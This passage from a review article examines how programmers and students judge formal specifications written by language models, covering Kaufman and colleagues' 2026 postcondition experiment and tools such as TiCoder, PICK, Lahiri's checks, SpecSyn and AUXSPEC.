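The paths show how participants could understand the rules and still miss the problem. On invalid specifications, participants who answered incorrectly were more likely to have drawn paths that obeyed the rules than those who answered correctly. Someone could draw three legal winning paths on such a map, as instructed, and never come across the legal path that loses. Others correctly answered "invalid" but supported that answer with a path that the specification ruled out. In the group without feedback, 34% of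 all paths broke the rules, so some of its correct answers probably came from people who had not found the real fault.

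## 2026: programmers judge postconditions written by language models

In July 2026, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues reported an experiment in which 86 Python programmers judged postconditions written by language models. Participants recognized 73.9% of the correct postconditions but only 49.0% of the incorrect ones, and they were about as confident when wrong as when right. English comments explaining the postconditions did not clearly help, and one kind of inaccurate comment seems to have done harm.

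The students who judged Daikon's output in 2012 also found incorrect statements harder to judge than correct ones, but they had less than a minute for each invariant. In 2026, two thirds of the participants were professional developers, and participants averaged more than two minutes per question.

### What the participants judged

Daikon needs recordings of a program's runs. A language model can instead read a description of what a function should do and write a postcondition that checks it. In *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?*, Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023) tried this on HumanEval, 164 short Python problems that OpenAI created for testing code generation. Each problem comes with a correct solution and a docstring, an English description at the top of the function. The researchers counted a postcondition as correct if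 the solution never violated it in tests, which averaged 775 per problem. Depending on the prompt, 63 to 77% of the postconditions from OpenAI's GPT-4 and 46 to 56% of those from its predecessor, GPT-3.5, were correct.

They also measured how many bugs each correct postcondition could catch. They had GPT-3.5 write hundreds of solutions to each problem, kept the faulty ones, and calculated the share that the postcondition rejected. When they asked GPT-4 for simple postconditions covering one aspect of a function, the share of correct ones rose from 63 to 77%, but the share of faulty programs that the average correct postcondition caught fell from 85 to 52%.

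Kaufman and colleagues took 26 functions from this collection, each with one correct and one incorrect postcondition from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. They left out postconditions that were trivial, very long or wrong only in their syntax, and three of the researchers independently reviewed the rest. In an online survey, each participant received ten function–postcondition pairs, with a balanced mix of correct and incorrect postconditions. The survey showed the docstring, the code, the postcondition and, in most cases, a comment explaining the postcondition. Participants had to assume that the code was correct. They judged whether the postcondition accurately described the function, rated how completely it did so, and rated their confidence in both answers from 0 to 5.

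A postcondition counted as correct here if it never failed when the function behaved as the docstring required. An incorrect postcondition was therefore too strong, while one that was merely too weak still counted as correct. As Endres and colleagues point out, even the expression `true`, which checks nothing, is correct in this sense.

The study assumed the code was correct, so participants did not have to choose between what it did and what its author intended. That ambiguity had affected the most-missed invariants in 2012. However, when asked whether a postcondition described a function, participants might still have misunderstood the question and rejected a true postcondition for leaving too much out. They could report incompleteness in a separate question, but some of the rejections recorded as wrong may be sensible objections to a weak specification.

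### Half of the incorrect postconditions got through

| Postcondition | Participants judged it rightly | Average time for right answers | Average time for wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 73.9% | 103 seconds | 108 seconds |
| Incorrect | 49.0% | 123 seconds | 97 seconds |

The odds of a right answer were about 2.8 to 1 for a correct postcondition and slightly worse than even for an incorrect one. Kaufman and colleagues found the ratio of these odds, 2.94, to be highly significant. Participants did no better than chance on the incorrect postconditions, but they were not simply guessing, because they accepted correct ones considerably more often than incorrect ones.

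The programmers' average confidence stayed between 3.98 and 4.14 out of 5, whether the postcondition was correct or incorrect and whether they judged it rightly or wrongly. As in the capture-the-flag experiment, confidence was little help in finding the incorrect postconditions they had approved.

Participants who accepted an incorrect postcondition took 97 seconds on average, compared with 123 for those who caught the error, a statistically significant difference. This doesn't show that slowing people down would make them more accurate, because finding a counterexample takes time, and careful people may be both slower and better at judging. In Hurley and colleagues' experiment with temporal logic, extra time brought little improvement.

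Kaufman and colleagues suggest two possible causes. People may tend to accept whatever an AI system proposes, or it may take more mental effort to show that a statement is false than that it is true. Nobody in the experiment judged postconditions written by people, so the results can't separate the two. Deference to AI may add to the problem, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The students in 2012 judged the output of Daikon, a much older kind of tool, and the affirmation bias in temporal logic appeared in a task that didn't involve reviewing an AI system's suggestions.

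The researchers designed the experiment to study comments and preregistered (recorded in advance) only their predictions about comments. They noticed the gap between correct and incorrect postconditions during early analysis and then investigated it, so this part of the work is exploratory. A pattern that researchers notice in their data is more likely to be a fluke than one they predicted. A fluke is improbable here, though, because the gap is large and Staats and colleagues had predicted the same pattern before finding it in 2012.

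### The function that fooled nine people in ten

The largest gap came from a function called `common`, which takes two lists and returns the elements they share, sorted and without repeats. The two postconditions are shown here with clearer variable names:

```
# Correct
all(x in first and x in second for x in result)
    and result == sorted(set(result))

# Incorrect
result == sorted([x for x in first
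                  if x in second and result.count(x) == 1])
```

The correct postcondition requires the result to be sorted, to have no repeats, and to contain only elements that are in both lists. Most participants who saw it (92%) accepted it, but only 10% of those who saw the incorrect postcondition rejected it.

The incorrect postcondition goes through the first list and keeps each value that is also in the second list and occurs exactly once in the result. It then sorts these values and requires the result to equal them. The condition `result.count(x) == 1` counts how often a value occurs in the result, not in the first list, so it doesn't exclude repeats, although it looks as if it does. For example, if the lists are [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the function correctly returns [1]. The postcondition keeps both 1s from the first list and drops the 2, then compares [1] with [1, 1] and reports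 an error.

A participant who checked the postcondition against the docstring would not have found this mistake. In both of the docstring's examples, the first list has no repeats, so the incorrect postcondition holds. One example repeats 5 in the second list, where it makes no difference. Swapping the two lists in that example would have exposed the mistake. Some participants in the 2002 experiment had similar trouble because a textbook's diagrams happened to agree with a false invariant.

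The correct postcondition has a serious gap too. It requires everything in the result to be common to both lists, but doesn't require the result to include everything they have in common. A version of `common` that always returned an empty list would satisfy both this postcondition and the incorrect one. The 92% answered correctly under the experiment's rules, but a reviewer who approved this postcondition as the whole specification would have allowed a useless function.

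Another postcondition, which Kaufman and colleagues use to introduce the problem, is both too strong and too weak. The function `has_close_elements` checks whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. If it returns true, the postcondition requires the list to contain two unequal numbers that differ by less than the threshold. This is too strong because for the list [2, 2] and a threshold of 1, the function correctly returns true, but the postcondition fails because the two numbers are equal. The postcondition is also too weak because it requires nothing when the function returns false. In the experiment, only 18% of participants caught an incorrect postcondition for this function, while 77% recognized a correct one.

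Participants generally tended to accept postconditions, but for `match_parens` they rejected the incorrect one 82% of the time and accepted the correct one only 18% of the time. Features of a particular postcondition can therefore outweigh the general tendency.

The percentages for single functions are imprecise because each is based on few judgements. After the researchers removed answers given in under 20 seconds, 719 judgements remained for 52 postconditions, about 14 each. The figures for `common` are consistent with 12 out of 13 people and 1 out of 10. These functions are also the most extreme of the 26, so a repeat of the experiment would probably find smaller gaps for them.

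### Comments did not clearly help

The researchers had predicted that comments would help participants, depending on the comments' quality. They compared four kinds of comment with no comment. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 wrote the comments, and the researchers sorted them by how they related to the postcondition. The examples below paraphrase comments on the correct postcondition for `common`. The times are estimates from the researchers' statistical model.

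| Comment | Relation to the postcondition | Example | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Says the same thing | The result's elements are in both lists, and it is sorted without repeats | 114.5 seconds |
| Over-specified | Adds a requirement | As above, but each element occurs exactly once in both lists | 109.6 seconds |
| Under-specified | Leaves out a requirement | The result's elements are in both lists, and it is sorted | 111.8 seconds |
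| Incorrect | Adds one requirement and leaves out another | The result contains all the elements that the lists share | 105.3 seconds |
| None | | | 94.3 seconds |

The comment in the "incorrect" row correctly describes the function but not the postcondition, which never checks that all the shared elements are present. A reader who compares the comment with the docstring will find that they agree, and may wrongly conclude that the postcondition makes this check.

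Participants with comments were not significantly more accurate than those without, even when the comment was exact. They also took longer, by about 20 seconds with exact comments. Accuracy was lowest with under-specified comments, at 54.3%, compared with 62.7% without a comment. It was significantly lower than with exact comments (odds ratio 0.58). Yet average confidence was higher with under-specified comments (4.25) than without a comment (3.99).

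The experiment does not rule out a modest benefit from good comments. The odds ratio implies that accuracy was roughly 67% with exact comments, a few percentage points higher than without comments. Programmers made only about 140 judgements for each kind of comment, too few to detect such a difference reliably.

The evidence of harm is also limited. Kaufman and colleagues summarize the harm as an effect of low-quality explanations, but the significant results concern only under-specified comments, one of three inaccurate kinds. The difference in accuracy had a p-value of 0.037, not far below the usual threshold of 0.05. The evidence for the increase in confidence is stronger (p = 0.005).

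### Explanations in other studies

Explanations of AI output seem to make people trust it more, which is useful only if the output is right. Li, Treude and Turel (2025), in *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, had 173 programmers attempt a JavaScript problem and then offered each a solution from GPT-4, with or without comments. Programmers who saw comments copied more of the solution into their own answer, whatever their expertise. All the solutions were correct, so the experiment doesn't show whether comments would also have led people to adopt faulty code.

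The abstracts of two studies on other kinds of question suggest a similar conclusion. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) reports that longer explanations made people more confident in a language model's answers even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) reports that people who checked factual claims with a model's help remained overconfident when they were wrong, but that the model's explanations left them less confident than retrieved evidence did, whether they were right or wrong.

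Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, gave 34 participants AI reviews of changes to a Python project. Some reviews contained only a recommendation to accept or reject the change, some added comments, and some also explained which lines had led to the recommendation. Participants trusted the most detailed reviews most (3.99 out of 5), but they followed the recommendation most often (89% of the time) when it came with comments alone. Gao and colleagues suggest that fuller explanations may prompt people to question a recommendation. How often participants agreed with a recommendation doesn't measure whether they were right to question it.

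There is also some evidence that explanations expose problems. *From Regulation to Requirements* (2026) describes a system that derives software requirements from legal texts. Practitioners identified a concern with 40% of requirements before they read a plain-language explanation and with 59% afterwards. They also rated the requirements as clearer and felt more confident about acting on them after reading the explanation. Some of the increase in concerns may have come from looking at the requirement a second time, and a concern is not necessarily a real error. Explanations may help readers more with understanding what a requirement means than with detecting a mistake in its logic.

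Explanations are more reliable when software has already checked the statements they describe. *Viverra* (Wu, Klopfenstein and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write C programs with assertions. A verifier checks the assertions, and the system translates the ones that pass into English comments. Crowdworkers answered ten multiple-choice questions about the programs, and they were more accurate with the comments on eight of them. On a question about the order of a program's output, accuracy rose from 40% to 100%.

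Each question in that study was about a fact stated in a comment, and readers could rely on the comment being true, although the guarantee was limited because the verifier followed loops for only five iterations. Participants in Kaufman and colleagues' experiment had to decide whether the postcondition itself was true. A comment that accurately restates a false postcondition in English is also false, so an English version helps readers with unfamiliar notation, but they still have to find the counterexample.

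Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, tested whether warnings and money would make people find such flaws. Ten marketing and sales professionals read English explanations of data analyses by a language model. Each task had a highlighted warning that the AI often makes mistakes, and the three participants who found the most mistakes could earn $6 on top of their $8 fee. The group caught no flaw consistently, and everyone missed some that could have led to bad business decisions. Half of the participants noticed when the model was supposed to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but tried only $1,000.

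Participants were more likely to notice a mistake in the explanation than a missing step. For instance, nobody named other factors that the model should have used to predict sales. A specification that is too weak poses the same difficulty, because its flaw is also an omission.

### Which postconditions people judged well

Participants had some sense of whether a postcondition was complete. They tended to rate correct postconditions higher when these could catch a larger share of faulty programs, but the correlation was only 0.18. If both sets of scores followed a bell curve, a participant would rate the stronger of two postconditions higher about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Kaufman and colleagues conclude that developers have an intuitive understanding of completeness. That seems to overstate what individual ratings show, although averaging the ratings of several reviewers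 might work better.

Participants also rated correct postconditions as more complete than incorrect ones (an average of 2.66 against 2.35). They may have sensed a problem in some of the incorrect ones without being able to identify it.

The odds of a right answer were about twice as high when a postcondition checked the type of the result (for instance, that it is a whole number) or required a number to equal some expression. Endres and colleagues had found that, on average, postconditions with type checks caught 27% of the faulty programs and those with equalities caught 89%, so a postcondition can be easy to judge and still catch most faulty programs.

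Participants did somewhat worse on postconditions with an "if", which readers of Z had also had trouble with. They also did worse when a postcondition described a particular element of a list, though neither result was clearly significant. Incorrect postconditions were slightly more complex than correct ones, but this did not account for the difference in accuracy. These analyses were exploratory, and the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons, so some of the smaller effects may be due to chance.

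As in 2012, participants' backgrounds did not predict their accuracy. Kaufman and colleagues looked at programming experience, knowledge of Python, practice in writing assertions, and use of language models. Most participants had between one and ten years of programming experience, so the results provide little evidence about people who have specialized in formal specifications for decades.

### Ten programmers think aloud

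To find out how people reached their answers, the researchers asked ten more programmers, seven of them professionals, to explain their thinking as they judged postconditions for five of the functions. These included `common`, `match_parens` and `has_close_elements`. All the postconditions had exact comments. Participants used five strategies, often several at a time:

- Clause comparison: matching the parts of the postcondition with the parts of the function or its description.
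- Logic walk-through: following the data through the postcondition to see whether it does what the function does.
- Positive examples: trying an input and output that satisfy the postcondition.
- Negative examples: trying an input and output that violate it.
- Intuition: deciding that it seems right or wrong without a systematic check.

Programmers often used clause comparison on the postconditions that survey participants had found easy. One programmer, for example, rejected an incorrect postcondition for `any_int` after noticing that it didn't require all the inputs to be whole numbers. Clause comparison doesn't reveal the mistake in the incorrect postcondition for `common`, because the mistake lies in how the parts work together. Every word in the description seems to have a counterpart in the postcondition: `sorted` for "sorted", a count of 1 for "unique", and a test of membership in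 the second list for "common".

The programmers in 2026 often formed an opinion of a postcondition before looking for a counterexample, whereas Staats and colleagues had assumed in 2012 that readers start by looking for one. The programmers used a negative example in 18 of the 29 cases where they judged a postcondition incorrect, and in 14 of those 18 they were confirming a suspicion they already had. A reader who works this way may never test a postcondition that looks right, though some participants did test such postconditions. One said that the correct postcondition for `match_parens` seemed right, then looked for a counterexample anyway.

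Intuition played a part in 12 of the 50 judgements, and seven of those 12 were wrong, compared with four of the other 38. People may have turned to intuition because a postcondition was hard to judge, so intuition did not necessarily cause the errors.

The totals also imply that these ten people did not share the survey participants' difficulty with incorrect postconditions. Between them, they judged 30 incorrect and 20 correct postconditions, called 29 of the 50 incorrect, and made 11 mistakes, so they must have wrongly accepted six and wrongly rejected five. They therefore caught 24 of the 30 incorrect postconditions (80%) and recognized 15 of the 20 correct ones (75%). Survey participants had caught an average of 49% of the incorrect postconditions for the same five functions.

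Ten people are too few to establish that thinking aloud improves judgement, and those who agreed to be interviewed may have been more capable or motivated. But the difference is large enough to suggest that the 49% reflects how people review postconditions in a survey, rather than a fixed limit on their ability to judge them.

### Old models and small functions

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were already several generations old when the experiment appeared. Kaufman and colleagues argue that this matters little because they were studying people rather than models. The argument holds for the statements in the experiment, since `common` would have fooled people no matter who wrote its postcondition. It is less convincing as a prediction about current tools. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones could be harder to catch or of a different kind. Reviewers who rarely see an error may also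 behave differently from participants who saw errors in half of the postconditions.

The functions were short and self-contained, and one assertion could describe most of what each did. Kaufman and colleagues expect people to have more trouble with larger programs and with several assertions at once. The experiment did not test this, but it is plausible because a reader would have more interactions to consider. Staats and colleagues expected the same in 2012 but found no such effect among classes of up to 150 statements.

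Participants also had little at stake, since they received a $12 gift card however well they did. They answered in a survey form instead of a programming environment, where they could easily have tried the postcondition on a list with a repeated element.

### Why high ratings do not settle the question

Researchers who build specification generators often evaluate them by asking people to rate the output, and these ratings look much more encouraging. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2024) built SpecGen, which uses GPT-3.5 to write specifications for Java programs. It sends each attempt to a verifier and returns any error message to the model. If the model still can't produce a specification that passes, SpecGen varies the operators, for example by changing "less than" to "at most", until one passes. Fifteen doctoral students rated specifications for 15 programs. SpecGen's averaged 4.54 out of 5, close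 to the 4.83 for those written by human experts. Daikon's and Houdini's each averaged 2.32.

Ma and colleagues had chosen programs that all three tools could handle, so the specifications had passed the verifier and few of them would have been false. The students did not have to decide whether the specifications were true. Their ratings show that they could tell a specification that described much of a program's behavior from one that described little. For a function that exchanges two values, for instance, they gave SpecGen's specification a 5 and Houdini's a 1.

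In *SpecSyn*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), some of whom worked on the earlier experiment, tested a wider range of tools. They asked 17 master's and doctoral students with training in formal specification to rate specifications of 14 C functions. For each function, the students saw one specification by human experts and four by tools that use language models, without knowing which was which. They rated how much each specification helped them understand the code and how well it captured what the function was meant to do.

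The table compares these ratings with the results of the tools, run with GPT-5, on a benchmark of 50 programs. Precision is the share of a tool's statements that a verifier accepted, and coverage is the share of the experts' statements that followed from the tool's. The experts' specifications score 100% on both by construction.

| Source | Precision | Coverage | Rating for understanding | Rating for capturing the function |
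|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoSpec | 67% | 16% | 1.61 | 1.62 |
| Preguss | 94% | 31% | 2.80 | 2.93 |
| SpecGen | 83% | 60% | 4.05 | 3.92 |
| SpecSyn | 97% | 76% | 3.78 | 4.07 |
| Human experts | 100% | 100% | 3.99 | 3.95 |

The students' ratings of SpecGen, SpecSyn and the experts did not differ significantly, although about one in six of SpecGen's statements failed verification on the benchmark, and more than a quarter failed when it used GPT-4 instead of GPT-5. The students did not necessarily overlook many false statements, because those about the 14 rated functions may have contained fewer errors than those in the benchmark as a whole, and a verifier sometimes rejects a true statement.

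Preguss had higher precision than SpecGen but much lower coverage, because it concentrates on preventing runtime errors. The students rated it more than a full point lower, and they seem to have given higher ratings to specifications that covered more. If developers choose tools by such ratings, they could favor a tool that generates more ambitious specifications, even if more of them are incorrect.

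## Ways to help people judge a proposed specification

A reader has to think of a case that breaks a false postcondition to reject it with confidence. The programmers in the 2026 experiment often didn't look for one, and English comments did not clearly help them. Other researchers have tried different aids since 2024. Some tools find revealing cases, so a person only has to say what should happen in each. Others run automatic checks before anyone reads the specification. One team had an expert review specifications slowly and support every objection with a test.

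### Questions about single cases

Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, describe TiCoder, a tool that asks programmers about tests before it shows them any code. The programmer describes a function in English, and TiCoder then works as follows:

1. A language model writes many versions of the function and many tests.
2. TiCoder runs every test on every version.
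3. It picks the test that splits the versions most evenly, and asks the programmer whether the expected result is right.
4. It discards the versions that conflict with the answer.
5. After a few more questions, it shows the remaining versions together with the approved tests.

TiCoder finds the most even split by counting the versions that pass and fail each test, then dividing the smaller number by the larger. A score of 1 means either answer removes half of the versions. A score of 0 means all the versions agree, so the answer removes none or all of them.

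The following round adapts an example by Fakhoury and colleagues. A function should return true if a text consists of exactly two groups of lowercase letters joined by an underscore, such as "aa_bb". Version A wrongly allows an initial capital letter and any number of groups. Version B wrongly allows any number of groups, and version C is correct.

| Proposed test | A | B | C | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
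| "Aa_bb" gives true | Passes | Passes not | Passes not | 1/2 |
| "aa_bb_cc" gives true | Passes | Passes | Passes not | 1/2 |
| "aa_bb" gives true | Passes | Passes | Passes | 0 |

Suppose TiCoder's question is about "aa_bb_cc". The programmer wants only two groups, so they answer no. A and B pass this test, so TiCoder discards both and keeps C. If the programmer answers yes by mistake, TiCoder discards C, the only correct version, and no later question can bring it back.

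Fakhoury and colleagues tested the method with 15 Python programmers, six from industry and nine from academia. (*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) calls all 15 professional developers, but the study's participant list contradicts this.) Each of the three tasks had one correct version of a function and four faulty ones by GPT-3.5. Participants had to pick the correct version or report that there was none. They could run the code and had 15 minutes per task. Each person did one task without TiCoder, one in which they judged two tests as right or wrong, and one in which they supplied the expected results of two tests.

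| Help | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 328 seconds |
| Judging two tests | 84% | 284 seconds |
| Supplying two results | 64% | 254 seconds |

The improvement from 40% to 84% was statistically significant (p = 0.001), but the improvement to 64% and the differences in time were not. Participants also reported less mental effort with either form of TiCoder.

Part of the benefit came from having fewer versions to choose from. After correct answers to both tests, three or four of the five versions remained, so a random guess would have been right 25 to 33% of the time instead of 20%. That increase of 5 to 13 percentage points is much smaller than the observed gain. The tests probably also helped people understand the task and gave them something to run. But the researchers had chosen tasks for which the tests eliminated one or two faulty versions, and in ordinary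 use a test may eliminate none. Each observed percentage is also based on only about 15 attempts.

Participants mostly judged the tests correctly, but their answers show how easily people can agree with a result they would not have worked out themselves. One function had to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. TiCoder's test correctly expected 0 for [1, 2, 4, 6], and everyone who judged it approved. Half of those who had to supply the result themselves answered 3. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might also have approved a test that expected 3. On another task both tests were wrong, and everyone who judged them noticed. These functions were only a few lines long, however. The students in Honfi's experiment judged tests for larger projects and typically accepted a third of the faulty ones.

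TiCoder also depends on disagreement between the versions. If they all contain the same misreading of the description, they agree on the case that matters, and TiCoder has no basis for choosing a test of it. Even when the versions disagree, the user's answer may not narrow the choice. In one example, the highest-ranked test used an empty list, which the function was not meant to handle. Of 80 versions, eight passed, 11 failed and 61 crashed. The right answer was "undefined", which eliminates none of them.

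To see how much the questions could help, the researchers replaced the programmer with a reference solution that always answered correctly. On 427 short Python problems, the first suggestion from a version of GPT-4 was correct 67% of the time without questions, 82% after one question and 84% after five. For 13% of the problems, none of the model's 100 suggestions was correct, so no questions could have led to a correct one.

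### Choosing between formulas by example

TiCoder's users approve a handful of tests, which form a very weak specification because they cover only a few inputs. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, from November 2026, uses the same kind of question to select a general formula in linear temporal logic. The learner starts with a few labelled traces and lists all the formulas up to a chosen size that agree with the labels. It then compares the simplest formula with another from the list. If some trace satisfies only one of the two, the learner asks a teacher whether that trace is acceptable, and the answer eliminates at least one formula. If no such trace exists, the two formulas are equivalent, and the learner drops the second without asking.

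For example, a robot picks up objects and delivers them. The learner's guess requires a delivery at some point after every pickup. The rival also forbids another pickup before that delivery. The trace "pickup, pickup, deliver" satisfies the guess but not the rival. A user who wants the robot to carry one object at a time rejects the trace, which eliminates the guess. In this example, the learner found the intended formula after 16 labels when the teacher hinted in English that a delivery should follow a pickup, and after 20 without the hint.

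In the experiments, the learner identified all 36 target formulas when it compared every rival. It started with ten labels and needed fewer than seven more on average, sometimes with millions of candidates. But the teacher was a program that knew the target formula and labelled every trace correctly, so the experiments provide no evidence about human accuracy. The guarantee that the learner will find the right formula also assumes correct labels, because one wrong label can eliminate the target.

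The error rate in Greenman and colleagues' survey was 8%. If users mislabelled traces at that rate and their mistakes were independent, only about one in four would label 16 traces without a mistake. Users may find it easier to judge a trace against what they want than against a formula, but a practical system would still need a way to recover from mistakes. It also couldn't learn requirements about anything the traces leave out. For example, if the traces record only pickups and deliveries, the system can't learn that the robot must also keep its battery charged, whatever it asks.

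*Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* (Prasad, Austen and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar method to help people review what a language model has written. Its tool, PICK, takes several candidate expressions and finds concrete scenarios that some candidates allow and others forbid. Users rate the scenarios, and PICK uses their ratings to narrow down the candidates in a few steps. The researchers applied it to temporal logic, access-control policies and regular expressions (patterns that describe sets of texts).

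Their abstract reports experiments in which PICK was a significant improvement over showing users the candidate expressions, but it gives no accuracy figures. It also reports that PICK helps people notice when none of the candidates is right. A reader who has to choose the best of several formulas may never consider that possibility. The method works only for languages in which software can compute how two expressions differ, which is not always possible for statements about ordinary programs.

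### Checking postconditions with right and wrong outputs

Software can also reject some bad specifications before a person sees them. *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (Lahiri, 2024) proposes two checks that require only a few tests, each with an input and its correct output. The first check finds a postcondition too strong if it rejects a correct output. The second tests whether a postcondition is too weak by altering the correct output, for instance by dropping or inserting an element, and counting how many of the altered outputs the postcondition rejects.

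Both checks would have exposed the postconditions for `common`, the function from the 2026 experiment that returns two lists' shared elements without repeats. Postcondition A is the one that the experiment treated as correct, and B is the one with the misplaced count. Suppose the lists are [1, 1, 2, 4] and [1, 4, 5]:

| Output tried | Is it right? | Postcondition A | Postcondition B |
|---|---|---|---|
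| [1, 4] | Yes | Accepts | Rejects |
| [1] | No, 4 is missing | Accepts | Rejects |
| [4] | No, 1 is missing | Accepts | Accepts |
| [1, 4, 5] | No, 5 is not shared | Rejects | Rejects |

The first row shows that B is too strong. The other rows show that A is too weak, because it catches only one of the three wrong outputs. If A also required every shared element to be in the result, it would catch all three.

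The result depends on the choice of test, because B rejects a correct output only if the first list repeats a shared element. Someone still has to think of such a list, or generate enough inputs to include one. In *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (March 2026), automatically generated tests exposed wrong specifications that would have passed a manually prepared set.

Lahiri applied the checks to specifications in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier that tries to prove that code meets its specification. Many Dafny specifications can't be run on an example, so the tool uses the verifier to try to prove that a given output satisfies the postcondition. For 64 specifications, the results mostly agreed with labels that other researchers had assigned by hand. But at least three specifications labeled "strong" were too weak. One, for a function that finds shared elements, had the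 same gap as postcondition A. Another was meant to describe the largest difference between any two numbers in a list, but required only that the result be at least that large.

The supposedly correct outputs were sometimes wrong too. For a function that cubes a number, someone had copied the expected result for 5 as 25 instead of 125, so the check rejected a correct postcondition. An altered output can also be correct. If a function may return shared elements in any order, the result is still correct after two of them are swapped, and a good specification should accept it.

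These problems make it hard to validate the checks. *Can LLMs Reason About Program Semantics?* (2025) compares a related measure with human judgements of 20 specifications, eight of which the annotators had labelled complete, and concludes that the measure is reliable. But if experts overlook the kind of gap that Lahiri found, agreement with them is not enough to show that the measure is reliable. None of these comparisons tested whether people judge specifications better after seeing the results of such checks.

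The checks also do not replace the user, whom Lahiri's 2026 article describes as the only oracle for whether a specification is correct. A language model can propose the tests, an approach that *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) investigated with GPT-5. But a model that has misread a requirement may repeat the mistake in both the specification and the tests. Taking the expected outputs from the code does not solve this problem if the code has a bug.

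Even correct code may never produce the output that would expose a mistake in a proposed specification. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs*, Faria, Trigo and colleagues (2026) give the example of a function that searches a list for a value and may return any position where it occurs. A model wrote a postcondition that required the first position. The code always returned the first position, so every output satisfied the postcondition. To find the mistake, a reviewer has to realize that when searching for 3 in [3, 2, 1, 3], the last position is also a correct answer.

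Faria and colleagues found such cases with tests that should fail. One test asserts that the search must return the first position. If the verifier can prove this from the postcondition, the postcondition is too strong. Their system generated specifications for 110 programs, and all but four were equivalent to those written by experts. One of the four had a postcondition that was too strong, and the other three had preconditions that allowed inputs the description excluded. Tests of this kind exposed all four, and the model then corrected them.

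### Dafny annotations with and without an assistant

In January 2026, Faria and colleagues also reported a usability study of their system, which they had built into a programming environment. Seven master's students with six weeks of experience in Dafny each attempted six tasks, three with the system and three by hand, with a limit of 15 minutes per task. In each task, they had to add the preconditions, postconditions and other annotations that Dafny needed to verify a short program, such as one that reverses an array.

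With the assistant, they succeeded in 85.7% of tasks and took 6.2 minutes on average. By hand, they succeeded in 42.1% and took 11.1 minutes. (The first figure corresponds to 18 of 21 tasks. The second matches 8 of 19 but no whole number out of 21, so two attempts may be missing from the calculation.)

These figures measure how well people produced annotations that passed the verifier, not how well they judged them. The assistant kept sending the verifier's errors back to a language model and trying again, so a student could succeed without reading the result. Software did much of the checking, as in the 2002 experiment. The researchers had also supplied tests that only a correct specification was supposed to pass. Dafny's verifier checks such tests against the specification and ignores the function's code, so a postcondition that is too weak usually makes them fail. Developers who start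 with only an English description would have to write those tests themselves or approve someone else's.

An earlier study found no such benefit when instructors, instead of a verifier, judged the result. Capozucca, Yampolskyi and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI assistants help students write formal specifications?*, asked 16 undergraduates to turn English requirements into specifications in the B-Method, which describes a system's states and the operations that change them. The students wrote one specification without ChatGPT and a later one with it. The later specifications were no more correct, and students who trusted ChatGPT less tended to do better. The study was small, had no control group and used models from 2023 and 2024, so it reveals little about current models. But it measured whether specifications matched the requirements. The success rates in the Dafny study measure this only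 as far as the supplied tests were thorough.

### Expert review with a test for every error

*AUXSPEC* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, November 2026) used a much slower method. Language models wrote specifications and code for 3,037 programming exercises in Lean, a language in which software can check proofs. Each specification had a precondition and two versions of the postcondition, one that described the right answer in logic and one that expressed the same condition in a form Lean could run on tests. All the specifications had passed tests with right and wrong outputs, and other language models had reviewed them.

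One of the researchers, who had experience with Lean, then reviewed 300 of the exercises without help from any model. The reviewer compared each part with the exercise's description and answered a fixed question about it:

- Precondition: does it allow exactly the inputs that the description allows?
- Postcondition: does it include every condition that the description places on the answer?
- Runnable postcondition: does it accept the same outputs as the other version?
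- Code: does it satisfy the postcondition, always finish, and run fast enough?

To record an error, the reviewer had to provide a test that exposed it, a written explanation, and a corrected file that compiled and passed the existing tests. The review found errors in 21 of the 300 exercises, and an attempt to prove the code correct revealed one more, so the automatic checks had missed errors in 22 exercises (7.3%). Ten had a wrong postcondition, three had a wrong precondition, and ten had faulty code, with one exercise counted twice.

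Most of the 22 known errors are known only from the review, so finding 21 of them doesn't mean that the reviewer caught 95% of all errors. Errors found by other means are a better test. Among the errors that Wang and colleagues list for the specifications alone, proof attempts had exposed five. The reviewer caught three of these and missed two. Five errors are far too few to estimate a rate, but they show that careful expert review can miss mistakes.

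One of the missed errors came from missing parentheses. The postcondition contained the clause "for every i, i < n → A ↔ B", where → means "implies" and ↔ means "exactly when". A reader would take this to mean that for every i below n, A holds exactly when B does. But Lean reads it as "(i < n → A) ↔ B". When i is not below n, the part in parentheses is automatically true, so B must also be true. As a result, the postcondition rejected every possible output. Checking this postcondition against a single correct output would have exposed the mistake, but the tests ran only the other version.

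The review found nine specification errors that proofs had missed. In these cases, Wang and colleagues had proved that the two versions of the postcondition agreed, but both versions contained the same misunderstanding of the exercise.

Besides the time available, this review differed from the experiments with students and programmers in requiring reviewers to produce an exposing test before they could reject a specification. A vague suspicion was not enough, so wrong rejections, which were common in 2012, should be rare. The requirement gives less protection against wrong acceptances, because reviewers needed no evidence to approve a specification. It may even increase them if a reviewer drops a justified suspicion after failing to find a test. Requiring evidence before approval doesn't necessarily solve this. In Hurley and colleagues' experiment, participants who drew three winning paths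 before they accepted a specification were not significantly more accurate.

The fixed questions may have helped more, since they draw attention to missing conditions as well as false ones. But Wang and colleagues had no comparison group, so nobody can tell how much the questions, the exposing tests, the reviewer's skill or the extra time contributed. Inside knowledge of the project probably helped too.

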